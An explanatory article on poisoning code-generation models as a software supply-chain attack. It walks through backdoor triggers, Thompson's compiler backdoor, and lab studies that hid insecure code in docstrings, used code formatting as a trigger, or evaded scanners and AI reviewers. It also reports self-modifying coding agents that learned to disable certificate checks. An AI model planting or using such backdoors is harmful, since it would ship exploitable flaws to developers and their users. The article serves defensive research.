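# Poisoning a code-generation model's training and fine-tuning as a software supply-chain attack

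## How a code model is trained and how its output reaches software packages

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or changes program code. It may work alone or inside a coding agent, a system that can also run commands, edit files and use tools. Developers train code models on code that other people wrote, most of it public, and programmers use the models' output in their own software. Poisoning a code model means tampering with its training, or with the finished model, so that it writes code that suits an attacker.

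Poisoning a code model is a form of software supply-chain attack, meaning an attack that reaches a program through something its makers used and trusted. In the familiar kind, attackers slip bad code into a popular dependency, a package of ready-made code that other programs load, and everyone who installs it gets the bad code. Once somebody notices, any project can begin the clean-up by checking whether it uses that package. A poisoned code model would spread a flaw without a shared package to check for. Two companies with no package, supplier or employee in common could end up with the same weak line, each in a file that its own programmers wrote or at least accepted.

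### From scraped code to a released model

Training starts with collecting code. Modern code models learn mainly from public open-source code, according to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024). Much of that code comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on projects (repositories). The first version of The Stack, a dataset used to train several open code models, contains 6 terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. The Pile, a more general 825-gigabyte dataset, includes 95 gigabytes from GitHub and 32 gigabytes from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where people post code snippets.

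Anyone can open an account on such sites and post code, so repository authors are the largest group with access to a model, but they also have the least control over it. They control every character of their own examples, but not whether a dataset includes them or what else the model is trained on. Ji and colleagues relay a warning from other researchers that attackers could easily add malicious files to existing repositories or create new repositories full of vulnerable code.

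Dataset maintainers then choose which repositories to copy, remove duplicates, filter by licence or quality, and publish the result. A dishonest maintainer, or someone who has stolen a maintainer's password, could add, rewrite or omit files. If they omit the files that do something safely, the model has only unsafe examples of it to learn from. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all published attacks insert or substitute text, and described poisoning by deletion as understudied.

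Pre-training comes next and is the first and largest stage of training. The model gets a stretch of text or code *x* and has to predict the continuation *y* that the original author wrote. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to lower −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which makes the real continuation more probable. The formula doesn't measure whether *y* is safe. If a risky call usually follows a certain kind of code in the training data, it becomes the likely suggestion after that kind of code, regardless of who put it there or why.

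Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. OpenAI made Codex, an early code model, by fine-tuning a version of GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, and Meta made Code Llama from its general model Llama 2. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scores can come from automated tests, other models or people. If a developer trains on users' ratings or on which suggestions they kept, each user has a small influence on the next version, and someone with thousands of accounts has more.

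Models now do some of the work at this stage too. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Anthropic says in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing that its model Claude helps build its successors by generating and processing training data and by carrying out automated evaluations and safety audits. A poisoned model doing these jobs would have roughly the same access as a dataset maintainer, and some of the access of an auditor.

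An insider at the developer can reach more of the training process than any of these people. Depending on their job, an insider might alter the data mixture, the training code, the scoring, or a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) between training stages. Outsiders would have trouble detecting these changes because developers seldom fully disclose their training data.

Access to the model widens again after release. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them change the model or its filters at any time without changing the interface customers use. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) places "open" models on a range, with fully open-source models, which also include their code and training data, at one end. Open-weight models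 often come with only the weights, and a downloader cannot tell from these what examples the model was trained on.

Someone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it and upload the result as a new model, perhaps under a new name. They need no access to the original training data and no help from anyone inside the developer. They fully control the weights and only have to persuade someone to use their copy.

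### One template call, poisoned several ways

Web programs usually build pages by filling gaps in a template with data such as a visitor's name. A visitor can enter a script instead of a name, so the program should escape the text first, which means replacing the characters that a browser would treat as code with harmless equivalents. Without that step, an attacker's script can run in other visitors' browsers. This is cross-site scripting, listed as CWE-79 in the public catalogue of software weakness types. Programmers often have two similar-looking template calls to choose from, one that escapes text and one that doesn't, and both produce the same page for an ordinary name such as Maria.

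An attacker can make a code model suggest the unescaped call where the programmer expected the safe one in two ways. The first is data poisoning, which means putting harmful examples into data on which someone else will train. For example, the attacker publishes repositories whose page-building functions use the unescaped call, and a developer who has never heard of the attacker trains on them. The second is model poisoning, in which the attacker takes a finished model, trains it to prefer the unescaped call, and passes it on as sound. Fendley and colleagues distinguish the two by who controls the training procedure, which is the victim in data poisoning and the attacker in model poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker may tamper with the data as well.

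If a poisoned model suggested the unescaped call to everybody, somebody would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model shows the harmful behaviour only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. For example, the model might write the unescaped call only in files that carry a certain company's copyright notice and the safe call everywhere else.

The same review describes this in symbols. Training data consists of pairs (*x*, *y*), here the code so far and its continuation. The attacker picks some of the pairs, the poison set, and applies two functions to them. A trigger function *T* changes the input (in the example, it adds the copyright notice), and a second function *L* changes the answer (it swaps the escaped call for the unescaped one). The model then trains on (*T*(*x*), *L*(*y*)) in place of the original pair. If *T* leaves *x* unchanged, there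 is no added trigger, and the bad behaviour appears on whatever kind of ordinary input the attacker selected. The trigger can also be what the review calls a "meta-trigger", a condition on meaning or form such as a change in sentence structure. A text search can find a fixed phrase, but someone would have to guess the style or topic before they could search for a meta-trigger.

Several measures recur in this research. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model produces what the attacker wanted. Clean performance is how well the model does on everything else, and an attacker wants it to stay normal because developers are unlikely to adopt a model that writes poor code. Persistence is how well the effect holds up under new conditions, including further training on clean data. Stealth can mean that the poisoned examples are hard to spot in a dataset or that the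 trained model is hard to identify as poisoned, and an attack can have one kind of stealth without the other.

Two related attacks exploit code models without changing their weights. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while it works. The second attack is possible because some models recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for developers to install it. In one test that Ji and colleagues cite, ChatGPT named at least one nonexistent package in its answers to more than 40 of 201 common questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript.

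### Poisoned or merely careless

Code models have always written some insecure code, even without an attacker's interference. In a 2021 test, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub's Copilot assistant contained a weakness from a list of the 25 most dangerous. Fu and colleagues (2024) examined 452 Copilot snippets from public projects and found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript ones. Ji and colleagues, who report both results, gave five models 67 requests for C code in early 2024. Almost half of the resulting snippets had bugs, though the requests came from a set designed to provoke them. These models are now old, so the percentages are poor guides to current ones, but the cause remains. Public repositories contain plenty of human code with known flaws and mostly don't enforce secure practices, and a model that learns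 to imitate that code learns its flaws too.

The same unescaped template call can come from a poisoned model or from one that learned the mistake from carelessly written code. The two cases differ in how the examples got into the training data and what their author intended, and a reader cannot determine either from the output. Ordinary mistakes also make poisoning harder to notice. If a model already makes a mistake fairly often, a somewhat higher rate in the cases the attacker targets looks like ordinary error.

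If a model escapes text properly for most users but stops when a particular company's copyright notice appears, with the task otherwise unchanged, the difference needs an explanation. It doesn't prove sabotage, because the company's public code may have been sloppy and the model may have learned the association from it. People too easily confuse three findings. Researchers who poison a model in a laboratory show that an attack can work. A released model that writes weaker code under some condition gives reason for suspicion. Proving sabotage requires showing that someone put the behaviour there on purpose.

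### From an accepted suggestion to a published package

After the model suggests the template call, a programmer accepts it or a coding agent writes it directly into the file. Someone saves the change as a commit, an entry in the project's history, usually under a human name. In many projects, the commit then goes into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, which colleagues and automated tests can check. After the merge, a build turns the source into a package, and the maintainer publishes it in a registry, a public index from which other people's software installs it. A flaw that remains in the published package also becomes a problem for the software that depends on it.

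Each of those steps is a chance to catch the line. Tests of whether the page works will pass, for the same reason that Maria's page looks right. Static analysis, which examines code for flaws without running it, is more likely to catch a weakness this well known, if the project uses it. Human review depends on how carefully people look. In a 2023 industry survey of 537 technology workers and managers, 76% thought AI code more secure than human code. Perry and colleagues found in the same year that students with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it secure, although other studies have found no significant difference.

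At this scale, even small rates can produce many flawed lines. Let *N* be the number of requests for page-building code, *t* the share of them that meet the trigger, *s* the attack success rate, *a* the share of suggestions that programmers accept and *r* the share of accepted ones that survive every check. The expected number of flawed lines is *N* × *t* × *s* × *a* × *r*. With invented figures of ten million requests, *t* = 5%, *s* = 40%, *a* = 50% and *r* = 90%, that number is 90,000. The attacker has to work to raise *s*, but a popular model already receives many requests.

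*N* is growing fast. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests in a month, roughly six times as many as in March. People may still rewrite or reject a first draft before its code is published.

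Anthropic relies on model-written code more than most companies. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes the amended filing, which reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024. Montoro points out that the company did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human edits, which would be the more useful figure here. Engineers there increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, but they cannot read 45 times faster than they did in 2024. Claude also does some of the reviewing. If a model had a blind spot for unescaped templates, whether accidental or planted, a second copy of the same model would probably miss them too.

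Open-weight models also spread in a different way, because each copy can be used to make other models. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 700 million downloads by April 2026, and that Chinese models as a group went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Download counts can overstate use because one automated system can fetch the same file many times, so the share of workloads is probably the better measure.

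Who runs which model is harder to establish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating this for American firms. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use and that much of the use is hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that their cases were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and that the uses included coding projects. The chairmen wrote that a model "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. Their concern and some of their proposals are specific to China, but an open-weight model from any country can be renamed and passed on in this way. A company could therefore be using a fine-tuned copy of a copy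 without knowing who trained the earlier versions.

### A component that ships with nothing

Software makers already keep some records of what goes into a product. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. A cryptographic signature lets anyone check that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. An attestation is a signed statement that someone ran a particular step, such as a build, on specified inputs and got specified outputs.

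All three are correct for the package with the unescaped template call: the SBOM lists the right packages, the signature matches, and the attestation ties the package to its source code. The bad line was already in the source before any of these records was created.

A code model is part of the software supply chain because it shapes the product, even though the package doesn't include the model. Security engineers have treated compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, the same way since Ken Thompson described a backdoored one in 1984. A code model acts one step earlier than a compiler, when the source code is written.

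That earlier position makes a code model's output easier to inspect but harder to remove. Programmers can read the source code that a model writes, whereas few people ever inspect a compiler's output. But a team that replaces a bad compiler can rebuild its program and get a clean one. When the team replaces a bad code model, every line that the old one wrote stays in the source until someone finds it, and if the repository is public, the next collector of training data may well pick it up.

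## The 1984 compiler backdoor and the check devised against it

Replacing a bad compiler requires a clean one, which can be hard to get. A compiler is a program, so programmers need a compiler to turn its source code into an executable, the file of instructions that the computer runs. Often they use an older version of the same compiler. The C compiler, for example, is written in C, so they need a working C compiler to build the next one.

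Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could exploit this circle. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the published version of his Turing Award lecture, he credited the idea to an Air Force review of the Multics operating system. According to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), this was a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who had warned that a backdoor in a compiler could survive recompilation.

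### How the backdoor disappears from the source

Thompson first changed the C compiler to recognize the Unix login program. Whenever it compiled that program, it added code that accepted a second password, which Thompson knew, for any account. The login program's source was unchanged, but the modification was visible in the compiler's source, and Thompson expected even a casual reader to become suspicious of it.

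To remove that evidence, he used a quirk of compilers that compile themselves, which he illustrated with a harmless example. C programmers write \v for a character called the vertical tab, whose numeric code is 11. A compiler that doesn't recognize \v can't compile source code that uses it, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The new compiler recognizes \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 with \v and build again. The source now defines \v circularly, as \v, and the number 11 remains only in the compiler's executable, which copies it into each new compiler it builds.

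Thompson did the same with the backdoor. He made a second change that caused the compiler to insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. (The inserted code has to contain a copy of itself, which is possible because programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own text.) He built this compiler once, installed the executable and deleted both changes from the source.

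A reviewer could now read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing, because the source no longer contained the backdoor. Rebuilding the compiler from that clean source wouldn't help, because the rebuild would use the bad executable, which would put both changes back. Reading an executable that size is slow, and Wheeler notes that Thompson's demonstration also corrupted the tool people would have used to read it.

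The attack took only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix (*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, research!rsc, 2023). Given the same clean source, the normal compiler produced an executable of 10,724 bytes and the backdoored one produced 12,918. Cox then rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source and could still log in as the administrator with the secret password.

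Around 1975, Thompson also got another group at Bell Labs to install the backdoored compiler. A bug made it grow slightly as it recompiled itself. The group noticed this and eventually broke the self-copying part while playing with it. Wheeler wrote in his dissertation that nobody ever detected the attack. He later corrected this in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, though it remains unclear whether the group realised that the growth was a sign of an attack.

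Real attackers have since used simpler versions of Thompson's attack. In 2015, developers of iPhone apps downloaded XcodeGhost, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming software Xcode that added malicious code to whatever they built. The security company FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 apps. This single tool put the same code into products from unrelated companies without using Thompson's self-copying method.

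### Compiling the compiler twice

Compiling a suspect compiler's source with a different compiler and comparing the two executables won't show whether the suspect has a backdoor. Even compilers without backdoors translate the same source into different instructions, so the files will differ either way. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a way to solve this problem in a short online post. Wheeler worked it out in detail, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and named it diverse double-compiling.

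Call the suspect executable *A*, its published source *s*, and the second, independent compiler *T*. Let *C*(*s*, *X*) be the executable that compiler *X* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the check goes as follows:

1. Compile *s* with *A* and confirm that the result is *A* again. A backdoored compiler passes this step, but a failure would mean that the tester hasn't reproduced the original build.
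2. Compile *s* with *T*, giving *B*₁ = *C*(*s*, *T*). This file will look nothing like *A*, but it should do the same job, because both are translations of *s*.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*₁, giving *B*₂ = *C*(*s*, *B*₁).
4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* matches its source *s*, then *A* and *B*₁ are two translations of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. So *B*₂ = *C*(*s*, *B*₁) = *C*(*s*, *A*) = *A*. If *A* contains a backdoor that isn't in *s*, *B*₂ won't contain it, because *A* wasn't used to build *B*₂, and the files will differ. If an earlier version of the compiler with different source built *A*, the tester compiles that version's source in step 2 and *s* in step 3.

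The proof assumes that *T* can compile the source and gives it the intended meaning. The compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. The tester needs the complete source, the original build settings, and a computer and comparison tool that nobody has tampered with. *T* can be slow, limited or even malicious in some unrelated way, but it must not contain a backdoor that affects this particular job. The defender has an advantage because they can choose *T* after the attack, or write their own, and repeat the check with several other compilers.

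Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. That compiler reproduced itself perfectly and compiled an ordinary test program correctly, but the double compilation exposed the corruption, and the differences between the files pointed directly to a login program.

GCC, a large, widely used C compiler, was harder to check. With Intel's compiler as *T*, the files didn't match at first. The build process had written a folder name into the executable and, contrary to its documentation, had failed to rebuild one of the libraries. After Wheeler dealt with both problems, the files were identical. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but its cause may well be harmless.

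A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, and the source itself could be malicious. In 2003, somebody tried to slip two lines into Linux that looked like an ordinary check but used "=" where a reader would expect "==". Double-compiling would not have caught them, because they were in the source. Someone still has to read the source, though programmers are used to reading that kind of code.

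### What carries over to code models

Programmers treat a code model much as they treat a compiler. They trust the tool and, if they check anything, they check its output. Those checks are falsely reassuring if the tool has a backdoor, because programmers can see a thousand good outputs and still know little about what the tool does when the trigger appears.

The self-reproducing cycle in Thompson's attack also has a counterpart in code-generation models, because some of a model's output ends up in its successors' training data. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls this kind of cycle, in which poisoned outputs poison later states, Thompson's attack "all over again".

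I think the comparison overstates how well the cycle works by itself.

Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly every time, but a model's output makes up only part of its successor's training data. Suppose a share *m* of the successor's examples of page-building code under the trigger comes from the poisoned model, the rest is clean, and the successor reproduces the mix. If the poisoned model writes the unescaped call *e* percentage points more often than a clean one would, the excess is *m* × *e* in its successor and *m*² × *e* in the one after that. An *m* of 1, as with Thompson's compiler, would preserve the whole effect, while an invented *m* of 30% would leave 9% of it after two generations.

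Real training is more complicated than this. A security filter would shrink the excess faster, while keeping all code that passes its tests could preserve it, since unescaped templates usually pass. Still, the fading helps the defender, and an attacker who wants a lasting effect probably has to keep tampering.

In the experiment closest to Thompson's, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools after seeing how they score on practice tasks. The underlying model's weights stay fixed, and the attacker controls only the practice tasks. These tasks required the agent to fetch data from servers whose security certificates a careful program would reject. The agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check, which stops an impostor from posing as the server.

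The researchers then gave the agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, with valid certificates. The Hyperagents system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, switched off the check in all 30 solutions in each of two runs. It never did so after practice on clean tasks. The Self-Improving Coding Agent did just as badly, even though three model reviewers examined each change it made to itself. The attack failed on the Darwin Gödel Machine until the researchers altered one of its internal prompts, which the attacker in this scenario couldn't do. Even then, it worked with only one of three models.

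Even after further practice on clean tasks, a contaminated agent from each of the three systems still produced the flaw in at least 28 of 30 solutions. Practice on a general security benchmark was little more effective. Only tasks designed with knowledge of this flaw brought the number down, to 8 in one system and zero in the other two. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this one was in instructions and tools that anyone could read.

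### Where the comparison breaks down

Diverse double-compiling depends on *s*, a text that specifies what the compiler should do, and a code model has no equivalent text. In a Cambridge lecture, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) contrasts the auditable source of older tools with the opaque training data of the new ones.

The nearest equivalent to *s* is the training data together with the training code and settings. A developer who kept all of these could in principle repeat the run and compare the weights, which might expose model poisoning. The comparison would not detect data poisoning, because an honest repeat on the poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model. This helps the attacker a great deal, because in compiler terms the malicious code is in the source, and the source is terabytes long.

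Comparing outputs bit by bit doesn't work either, because two sound models asked for the same page will write different code, and one model may give a different answer on a second try. Untampered compilers also produce different outputs, but Wheeler's second compilation removes that difference. Models have no equivalent step. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) proposes a looser check, in which several independent models validate code by consensus and disagreement points to an anomaly. For the template example, a tester could compare only whether each version escapes the visitor's text.

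Cross-checking code models against each other depends on the models being independent. Wheeler discusses a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. He argues that this hardly affects double-compiling, where the only input that matters is the compiler's source. Code models receive endless different requests, and many were trained on the same public repositories, so they could easily make the same mistake. Two models with different names could even be copies of the same open-weight model. Cross-checking would work best against a backdoor in a single model and worst against poisoned public data that all the models had trained on.

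The defender's biggest advantage is that the flaws a code model introduces stay visible in the source code. The attacker can't hide the unescaped call by deleting it, as Thompson deleted his changes from the compiler's source, because that would also remove the flaw.

A model's backdoor is also less exact than a compiler's. Thompson's code looked for one particular line of the login program, and rewriting that line would have disabled the backdoor. Roesner and Kohno's agents switched off certificate checks even when fetching something was only incidental to a larger task, such as looking up a city's coordinates. An attacker therefore needs to know less about the target's code, but the flaw may also appear where the attacker didn't want it, giving others a chance to notice.

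Even then, an unescaped call doesn't reveal its author's intent the way the extra code in the corrupted Lisp compiler did. That code checked for a login program, which serves no purpose in a legitimate compiler.

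## Experiments that taught code models to write insecure code

Since 2021, several teams have poisoned code models in the laboratory and measured how often the models wrote the flaw the team had chosen. None of these experiments involved a poisoned model found in use. The teams assumed attackers with different capabilities and measured success differently, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

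### Weak encryption for chosen developers

Poisoning experiments on code completion began in 2021 with *You Autocomplete Me*, by Schuster, Song and colleagues. They poisoned two autocompleters, models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One was based on GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million weights, and the other was Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. The team trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories.

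"You Autocomplete Me" describes attacks that trained code-completion models to suggest three security flaws, each of which depends on a single word or number. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately. Identical blocks look identical after encryption, so an eavesdropper can see patterns in the original. The second was SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections, and the third was a low iteration count in password-based encryption, which makes passwords easier to guess. Programmers already made all three mistakes, so the suggestions would not have looked odd.

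The team tried both data poisoning and model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker controls only some public repositories. Developers of autocompleters usually picked repositories by their number of GitHub stars. About 600 stars put a Python repository in the top 5,000, and some websites sold stars. In model poisoning, the attacker might be the supplier of an editor plugin. Most of the attacks used between 800 and 2,400 poisoned files.

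Before the attack, GPT-2 never suggested ECB first when a programmer had to choose an encryption mode, but it always did after either kind of poisoning. Data poisoning also raised SSLv3 from 2.2% of first suggestions to 90.5%. The results for Pythia were less consistent, with SSLv3 reaching 39.5% but ECB never becoming its first suggestion.

Schuster and colleagues then aimed the attack at particular projects. They looked for text that appeared in most of a project's files and almost nowhere else, such as an author's email address or the name of an internal module. In one project, the text was an arrangement of comment marks and blank lines at the top of each file. The poisoned examples paired this text with the insecure choice, and other examples without it had the secure choice.

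With model poisoning, GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 73.6% of test files from the targeted projects and 0.3% of the others. Outside the targets, the probability it gave ECB fell from 7.7% to 0.3%, so anyone else who tested the poisoned model for this flaw would have found it safer than the original. Data poisoning was less precise, with ECB ranked first in 49.5% of the targeted files but also in 22% of the rest, even though the researchers had raised the number of poisoned files to 6,000 per target.

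Neither version of the attack reduced the models' ordinary accuracy much. GPT-2's top five suggestions included the right answer 92.7% of the time before poisoning and about 92% after most of the model-poisoning attacks. Data poisoning caused no measurable loss.

Two of the defences tried to identify poisoned training files from unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. The researchers gave them the attacker's own files as examples, which was an unrealistic advantage. Even so, in one test, a defence that caught 86% of the poisoned files also flagged 81% of the clean ones.

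Fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of the network and then retrains the model on trusted code, worked better. It stopped GPT-2 from ranking ECB first, but reduced its accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points, and Pythia's by up to 6.9. The researchers considered these losses too large for a commercial product, though a bank might accept them.

### Poison in the comments

The poisoned files in that experiment contained the insecure code in plain view, so a dataset maintainer could have scanned for it and removed them. In *TROJANPUZZLE* (2023, revised 2024), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues tested attacks designed to get past such a scan. Their attacker controls a few of the public files that a developer collects for fine-tuning and doesn't need to know how the model works.

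One attack put examples of insecure code into docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python files. Static analysis tools generally skip this text, but models learn from it. The TrojanPuzzle attack also left a telltale word out of every example, so a search for the complete insecure call would find nothing. The model had to learn to take the missing word from elsewhere in the programmer's file.

The researchers fine-tuned two of Salesforce's open-weight CodeGen models, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, each on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tested four flaws, including an unescaped template call, with 40 unfinished files for each. They counted an attack as successful on a file if at least one of the model's first ten suggestions contained the exact insecure code.

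By this measure, openly poisoned code succeeded on 41.9% of the files with the smaller model, docstrings on 41.3% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4%. Hiding the poison in explanatory text therefore barely lowered the success rate, while leaving out a word halved it. Because one insecure suggestion out of ten was enough for a file to count as a success, as few as 4% of all suggestions could have been insecure in the first two attacks. Even before any poisoning, the model wrote one of the flaws, which lets visitors read files outside the intended folder, at least once in ten suggestions for 12.5% of the files.

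Adding clean data did little to weaken the attacks. When the researchers doubled the fine-tuning set and kept the same 160 poisoned files, TrojanPuzzle still succeeded on 20% of the files and the docstring attack on 34.8%. Later researchers tested whether the same holds for pre-training, on a far larger scale. The bigger model was slightly harder to poison. The template flaw was the hardest to teach, probably because the models had rarely seen it. The researchers found the insecure call only seven times in 18,310 repositories.

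The researchers tested ordinary performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests. Given 50 tries at each problem, the smaller model solved 17.7% after three rounds of clean fine-tuning and 14.6% after three rounds on poisoned data, a difference of about five problems. For the larger model, the poisoned versions did slightly better than the clean one.

Fine-pruning worked less well here than against GPT-2. On the one flaw the researchers tried, it reduced the docstring attack from 77.5% to 52.5%. It also depends on having clean code for retraining. When the researchers included ten poisoned files among the 10,000 retraining files, the first three rounds did not weaken the attack.

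Companies that fine-tune on a small downloaded dataset may be more exposed. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) trained three small models to turn English descriptions into Python. They replaced secure answers with insecure ones and used no special trigger, so the attack affected anyone who asked for that kind of code. With 20 poisoned examples, 2.9% of the dataset, the two pre-trained models wrote insecure code for 12% to 41% of the relevant test descriptions, compared with none without poisoning. With up to 40 poisoned examples, the highest rate was about 81%, and the quality of the pre-trained models' code didn't measurably change. The dataset stayed the same size, so it's unclear from these results whether the number of poisoned examples mattered or their share of the dataset.

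### Flaws that scanners miss

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called CodeBreaker. It assumes that the victim scans both the training files and the model's suggestions, and that the attacker doesn't know which tools the victim uses. CodeBreaker taught the model to write known flaws in forms that static analysis missed in both places. GPT-4 often missed them too when reviewing the code.

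As before, 160 of the 80,000 files were poisoned, and the model was the smaller CodeGen. In one test, the flaw was the unescaped template call and the trigger was a particular comment in the programmer's file. After one round of training, 178 of 400 suggestions contained the flaw when the comment was present, and 2 of 400 when it wasn't. The poisoned models did as well on HumanEval as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

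A comment like that is unlikely to appear in a stranger's file by chance. The researchers also tried using a line that many web programs already contain as the trigger. The flaw then appeared in 157 suggestions with the trigger and 32 without it, so the more natural trigger made the backdoor easier to notice. According to Yan and colleagues, TrojanPuzzle's trigger changed in a similar way, from added phrases or lines of code in the original version to the programming task itself in the January 2024 revision.

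The researchers also watched ten programmers use the poisoned model. The participants had 5.7 years of experience on average, and six had worked or studied in security. Nine accepted at least one of two insecure snippets unchanged, and the tenth edited both without removing either flaw. The group's security experience gave little protection. Participants accepted code from a clean model about as often. A laboratory exercise with ten people can't establish a rate for working programmers, who may have colleagues checking their changes.

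### Formatting as a trigger

A trigger phrase is awkward to use against a code-completion tool because the tool builds its prompt from code the programmer has already written, and an outside attacker normally can't add to that code. The trigger in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) is formatting that many programmers already use.

Python programmers often run formatters, which change the spacing and line breaks in code but not what it does. Popular formatters such as Black and Yapf each leave a recognisable layout. Tran and colleagues took the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, excluded unsuitable ones, and found that 68% of the rest enforced a style on proposed changes. If a model has a backdoor triggered by Yapf's layout, anyone who runs Yapf activates it without typing a special word.

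In this model-poisoning attack, the attacker uploads a fine-tuned open-weight model to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, along with a recommended prompt template and a claim that the model writes secure code in the user's own style. The attacker does nothing further after the upload. The imagined victim is an experienced programmer who uses the model for completions and runs a formatter in the same editor.

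The paper states the attacker's goal as a formula. Let *P* be a prompt, which consists of an instruction and the developer's unfinished code *c*. Let *S* be all code in the trigger style, *v* the chosen weakness and *m*(*P*) the code that model *m* writes in reply. A detector *d* gives 1 if that code contains the weakness and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants the model that maximises

Pr[*d*(*v*, *m*(*P*)) = 1 | *c* ∈ *S*] + Pr[*d*(*v*, *m*(*P*)) = 0 | *c* ∉ *S*].

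The first term is the probability of insecure code when the developer's file has the trigger formatting. The second is the probability of code without the weakness when the file lacks that formatting. Their sum equals 1 plus the rate of insecure code with the trigger minus the rate without it, so any model that ignores formatting scores exactly 1, however often it writes insecure code. A perfect backdoor scores 2. The score doesn't measure whether the code works, so the researchers had to measure that separately.

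To build the backdoor, the team tried fine-tuning a model on insecure template code from public repositories, but only 2.3% of its completions had the flaw. The team then had a model write about 119,000 scripts, some secure and some not. They fine-tuned in two stages, first on real code in five styles and then on examples that tied one style to the flaw. The backdoor didn't form when they combined the two stages in a test on a smaller model.

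The poisoned model also writes a short sentence about the formatting before it writes the code, and the programmer's tool hides this sentence. Someone who ran the model directly could read it, but it would look natural in a model advertised as following the user's style.

### How often the formatting worked

The main target was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which led one ranking of open-weight code models in May 2025. The researchers poisoned a separate copy for each of five weaknesses and tested each copy on real scripts that performed the relevant kind of task. They removed one function from each script and had the model fill it in, once with the script formatted with Yapf and once with it unformatted. They counted a completion as insecure if CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, found the weakness in the finished script.

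| Weakness | Original model, Yapf | Poisoned model, Yapf | Original model, unformatted | Poisoned model, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, failing to check input | 3.4% | 90.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| CWE-22, access to files outside the intended folder | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| CWE-78, running input as a system command | 0.0% | 80.9% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 0.3% | 95.2% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
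| CWE-89, running input as a database command (SQL injection) | 4.2% | 35.3% | 3.0% | 1.1% |

For CWE-20, the formula gives the original model 0.034 + 0.966 = 1 and the poisoned model 0.909 + 0.942 = 1.851. The average gap between formatted and unformatted code across the five weaknesses was 68 percentage points. The backdoor was less well hidden for cross-site scripting, which rose from 1.2% to 9.5% on unformatted code. A tester who still had the original model for comparison might notice that increase.

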